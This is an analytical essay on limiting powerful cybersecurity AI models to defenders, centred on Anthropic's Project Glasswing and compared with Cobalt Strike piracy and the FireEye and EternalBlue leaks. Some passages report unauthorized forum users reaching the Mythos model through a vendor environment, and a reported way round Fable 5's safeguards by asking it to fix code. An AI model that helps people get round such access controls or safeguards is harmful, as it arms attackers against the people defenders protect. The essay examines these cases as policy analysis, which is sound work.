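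Review inside the government doesn't expose sensitive details to terrorists, and it could have caught the problem with Clear Vision. When Tucker wrote his article, each agency judged whether its own projects complied with the treaty, and he wanted a board drawn from several departments to do it instead. But a rival has little reason to trust another state's internal review. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offense and defense are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Openness is therefore riskiest in fields where defensive and offensive work are hard to tell apart, which is also where rivals most need it.

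A government can instead choose work that its rivals can recognize as defensive. Tucker's proposal to renounce the creation of more dangerous pathogens would do this in biology, but governments would learn about some threats later. In software, the nearest equivalent is to fix flaws publicly, and Buchanan suggests that a state could earn trust by reporting the flaws it finds instead of saving them for its spies. Chinese networks run many of the same browsers and open-source programs as American ones, so a fix protects both, and Chinese engineers can check that it works, although criminals can read it too. Until a flaw found through Project Glasswing is disclosed, a Chinese official has no way to know whether the NSA has it.

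## Can access be limited to defenders?

Project Glasswing, which Zhou Hongyi criticized for shutting out Chinese firms, is an example of managed access. Whoever builds a dangerous tool or finds a dangerous flaw shares it only with vetted users, which gives them a head start on repairing whatever it could be used to attack. In 2019, Thompson wanted something similar for hacking tools, and the Microsoft team released its toxin data that way.

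Managed access works only if repairs reach the people at risk before attackers catch up. How long that takes depends on who has to install the repair. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), a serious flaw that the model finds takes two weeks on average to patch. Suppose a software maker learned of one on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the program. A browser that updates itself would be safe by the end of that month. A hospital that took 471 days to install the patch, the average that Guo and colleagues give, would be safe in August 2027. A six-month lead over attackers would protect the browser's users but leave the hospital exposed for another ten months.

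### Earlier attempts to keep attack tools in the right hands

Penetration testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Its owner, Fortra, checks buyers before selling them a license. But the program runs on the buyer's own computer, so criminals needed only one leaked copy to remove the license check and share the program for years. Google Cloud collected pirated copies in 2022 and found that they were usually at least one release behind the current version. Vetting therefore gave paying customers a lead of about one release, which matters little when an old release still works against most networks.

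The software's owner, Fortra, and the police later regained some control. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led a week-long operation with police from several other countries. They reported 690 addresses linked to criminal use of the software to internet providers in 27 countries, which had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years. The police operation doesn't explain the whole drop, because those two years began before it and include a 2023 court order that Fortra and Microsoft obtained against the pirates. Some criminals had also moved to other frameworks, such as the open-source Sliver, so attacks may have fallen by much less than 80 percent.

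In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that a foreign government's hackers had stolen the programs its red team used to test customers' defenses. With the announcement, it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that help security software recognize the tools. It also listed the 16 known flaws that the tools exploited, so that customers could patch those first. At the time, FireEye had not seen anyone use the stolen tools.

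FireEye's response is a good model for handling a leak, but it worked because the company had noticed the theft and knew what the thieves had taken, and because none of the stolen tools relied on a secret flaw. Anthropic could not respond the same way if someone stole its list of unrepaired flaws, because most of those flaws have no patch to recommend.

EternalBlue, the leaked exploit behind the WannaCry attack, is weaker evidence. The US National Security Agency built it to break into computers, so the leak shows that even an intelligence agency can fail to keep its tools secret, but not that defensive work arms attackers. EternalBlue is better evidence of how slowly repairs can take effect. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, a month before the exploit became public, but many organizations, including a large part of England's health service, were still vulnerable when WannaCry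 struck 59 days later, on May 12.

### From fifty organizations to three tiers

Project Glasswing began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

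The roughly 150 organizations that joined Project Glasswing in June include some in power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

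Anthropic then moved from choosing partners to limiting what each kind of user can do. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a version of the next Mythos model that anyone could use, with filters that send risky requests to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a way to give people the model's results without giving them direct access to it. A customer scans its own code with a product that returns a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. This is a sensible way to lower the risk, but it doesn't remove it, because a list of flaws is valuable to an attacker too. The product's safety therefore depends on customers scanning only code they own.

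Since October 6 vetted users have applied for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
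| Specialized Access | Organizations only | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, which is the least restricted. Each member is limited to 25 users, but if all of the roughly 200 members filled their places, about 5,000 people would have this access.

### The users who got in on the first day

The restriction on Mythos failed almost at once, apparently without much harm. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor.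 The group guessed where the model was located from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor.

A group that reportedly gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model had used it regularly, but not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) adds that the company had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems.

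David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that if a random forum got in, China must have done so already. That is a guess, and nobody has published evidence for it. But he is right that the forum's access makes China's more likely. Spies are harder to catch than curious amateurs and would have been much less likely to talk to a reporter.

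Unlike the people who pirated Cobalt Strike, the group used a model that ran on computers it did not control, so Anthropic could cut off its access without leaving a working copy behind. Someone who stole the model could run it indefinitely, as people still run ARTEX from the copies that survived its withdrawal. Keeping a tool on the maker's computers makes a leak much easier to stop, though it doesn't prevent one.

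### How long the lead lasted

Attackers can also wait for an equally capable model that nobody restricts. In early June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. UK AISI estimates that open models run four to eight months behind the best closed ones, which would mean that open models match Mythos between August and December 2026.

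The evidence since then is consistent with a lead of some months. In David and Gervais's test in May, each of the other models missed at least half of the flaws linked to Mythos. The NCSC saw a rise in AI-assisted attacks about five months after the launch, but those attacks involved familiar weaknesses. The rise therefore shows only that open models had become good enough for ordinary break-ins, which Glasswing's lead in finding obscure flaws did not prevent.

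Anthropic has kept its newer Mythos models under the same kind of restriction, so vetted defenders still have an advantage over anyone with an open model in finding the next set of flaws. For the flaws that the April model found, that advantage is running out or has already gone, and protection now depends on how many have been repaired.

### How many flaws have been repaired?

Outsiders can't tell how many of the more than 10,000 serious flaws the partners found in the first month have been fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the program's results, points out that no public count includes the fixes that firms such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make in their own software. Some partners have given figures. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude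 model. Mosk found that the firms also disclosed far more flaws after the launch, and owners can responsibly disclose only flaws they have fixed or are about to fix.

Open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found there. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

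| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers released 532 patches in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. At that pace they would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws. The real wait should be shorter, since many of the reports are recent and some describe things that aren't flaws. But the dashboard counts patches that maintainers have released, and Anthropic says a release doesn't guarantee that people have widely installed the patch.

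Some critics count far fewer repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217, only 15 of them in the two months to November. It counts entries marked "fixed" in a separate public ledger, whereas the dashboard counts every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. The dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By that count, maintainers released 208 more by November, so repairs had not stalled. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells data about software flaws, as KIberblick mentions, but it is right that most findings are still unpatched.

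#### Why repairs are slow

There are too few people to check the findings. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by early October and had reviewed about 6,000. In response, it launched a scanner that sends maintainers who sign up reports that no person has checked. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that Anthropic also recruited 11 firms to bring its models to the defenders of industrial systems.

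The scanner moves the checking to maintainers, many of them volunteers. Some had already asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The rest were still awaiting a decision. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but these were only about a sixth of the total, and the firms counted as confirmed some real bugs that a maintainer might reasonably decline to fix. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way.

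Many of the unrepaired findings are duplicates, trivial or wrong, so the backlog is less frightening than its size would make it seem. But maintainers have to spend scarce hours finding out which ones matter.

Repairs go much faster when the owner of the code does the scanning. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a publicly available model, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, but the customers also had paid staff and were responsible only for their own code. KIberblick's publisher runs its own small search for flaws and says that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings, which it credits to checking each one before reporting it. More money for checking and patching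 would probably do more good for open-source software than a better model.

#### What the backlog gives away

Reporting a flaw means that more people know about it before it is fixed. Besides Anthropic and the security firms, maintainers of 680 projects now have descriptions of weaknesses in their own software, and a volunteer's email account is easier to break into than an AI company. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. That is reasonable for minor flaws, but if overworked maintainers did the same with serious ones, access would no longer be limited to defenders.

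Other people also find flaws that are still waiting to be reported. The ledger listed two duplicates in early September and about 1,650 in November. Garrity had predicted something like this, reasoning that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it. Some of the duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own lists, so the increase may overstate how often others found the same flaws. But Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other honest researchers can find these flaws, attackers can too.

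So far attackers have done little with the model's findings. VulnCheck credits 442 publicly cataloged flaws to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have exploited, or about one in 220. Garrity takes this as a sign that the findings are not very dangerous, but the number would also be low if managed access had worked, because owners would have patched the flaws before attackers could exploit them. The count also leaves out the thousands of findings that are not yet public.

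### Who decides who is a defender?

OpenAI first mocked Anthropic's caution and then adopted much the same system. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". On April 30, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. It later gave vetted researchers and organizations a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, for finding flaws and studying malware. The main difference was that OpenAI let researchers and organizations apply to be vetted, while Anthropic at first chose its partners for Mythos, and outsiders spent two months lobbying it for access. The October tiers brought Anthropic closer to OpenAI's approach.

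Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new center of power, in which two companies help decide which security firms have the best tools. A firm that Anthropic turns down may lose customers to one it accepted. The companies also earn money from these tools, and Anthropic charges participants for Mythos Preview once their credits run out. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant it rejects has nowhere else to appeal, though this doesn't mean the company has chosen badly. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be better suited to such work in the medium term.

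Secrecy makes the choices hard to judge from outside. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company reported thousands of flaws but withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic partly answers this by publishing a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the details, for findings it has reported or plans to report. Once a flaw is public, anyone can check its details against the hash to confirm that Anthropic did not make up or alter the finding after publishing the hash. The hash reveals nothing useful to attackers, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether a flaw is serious until the details come out.

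#### The export order of June 12

The US government has shown that it can overrule the companies. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all customers in response. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The shutdown was over by August 21, when Anthropic was again offering Mythos 5 to customers.

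The order contained no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the results were minor and that other public models could produce them. If that account is right, the government understandably treated an ordinary defensive request as a dangerous one, since a model must find a flaw before it can fix it.

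A rule based on nationality also works badly for defense. Glasswing had just added partners in more than 15 countries, and their software runs on American networks too. Any partner that had already switched to Mythos 5 lost access overnight, although the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Defenders who plan their repairs around a restricted model have to allow for the chance that they might lose access to it.

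#### Small organizations and independent researchers

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members. Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hurt small companies most, because they can't keep up.

How much the exclusion matters depends on the type of weakness. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, a village school benefits even if it has never heard of Glasswing, so giving the limited access to makers of widely used software was a good choice. But the attacks that the NCSC described in November began with weaknesses such as a forgotten key, which software makers can't fix for their customers. Small organizations need help with their own networks, and the public models and hidden-model products can provide it if those organizations have someone to act on the results.

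Individual researchers can apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover writing exploits. Several of the people Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed write exploits independently. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it is at least a year old, employs two certified testers and shows evidence of recent work, but reviews are taking longer than the promised two weeks. Reviews for the lowest tier are quicker. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon.

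Honest testers who are refused access, or don't want to wait for it, can connect an open model to a public framework, as many of ARTEX's users did. The restriction slows them down and lowers the quality of their work somewhat, and it hinders a determined criminal about as much. It also keeps more legitimate copies of these frameworks online, so investigators have a harder time telling which ones belong to criminals.
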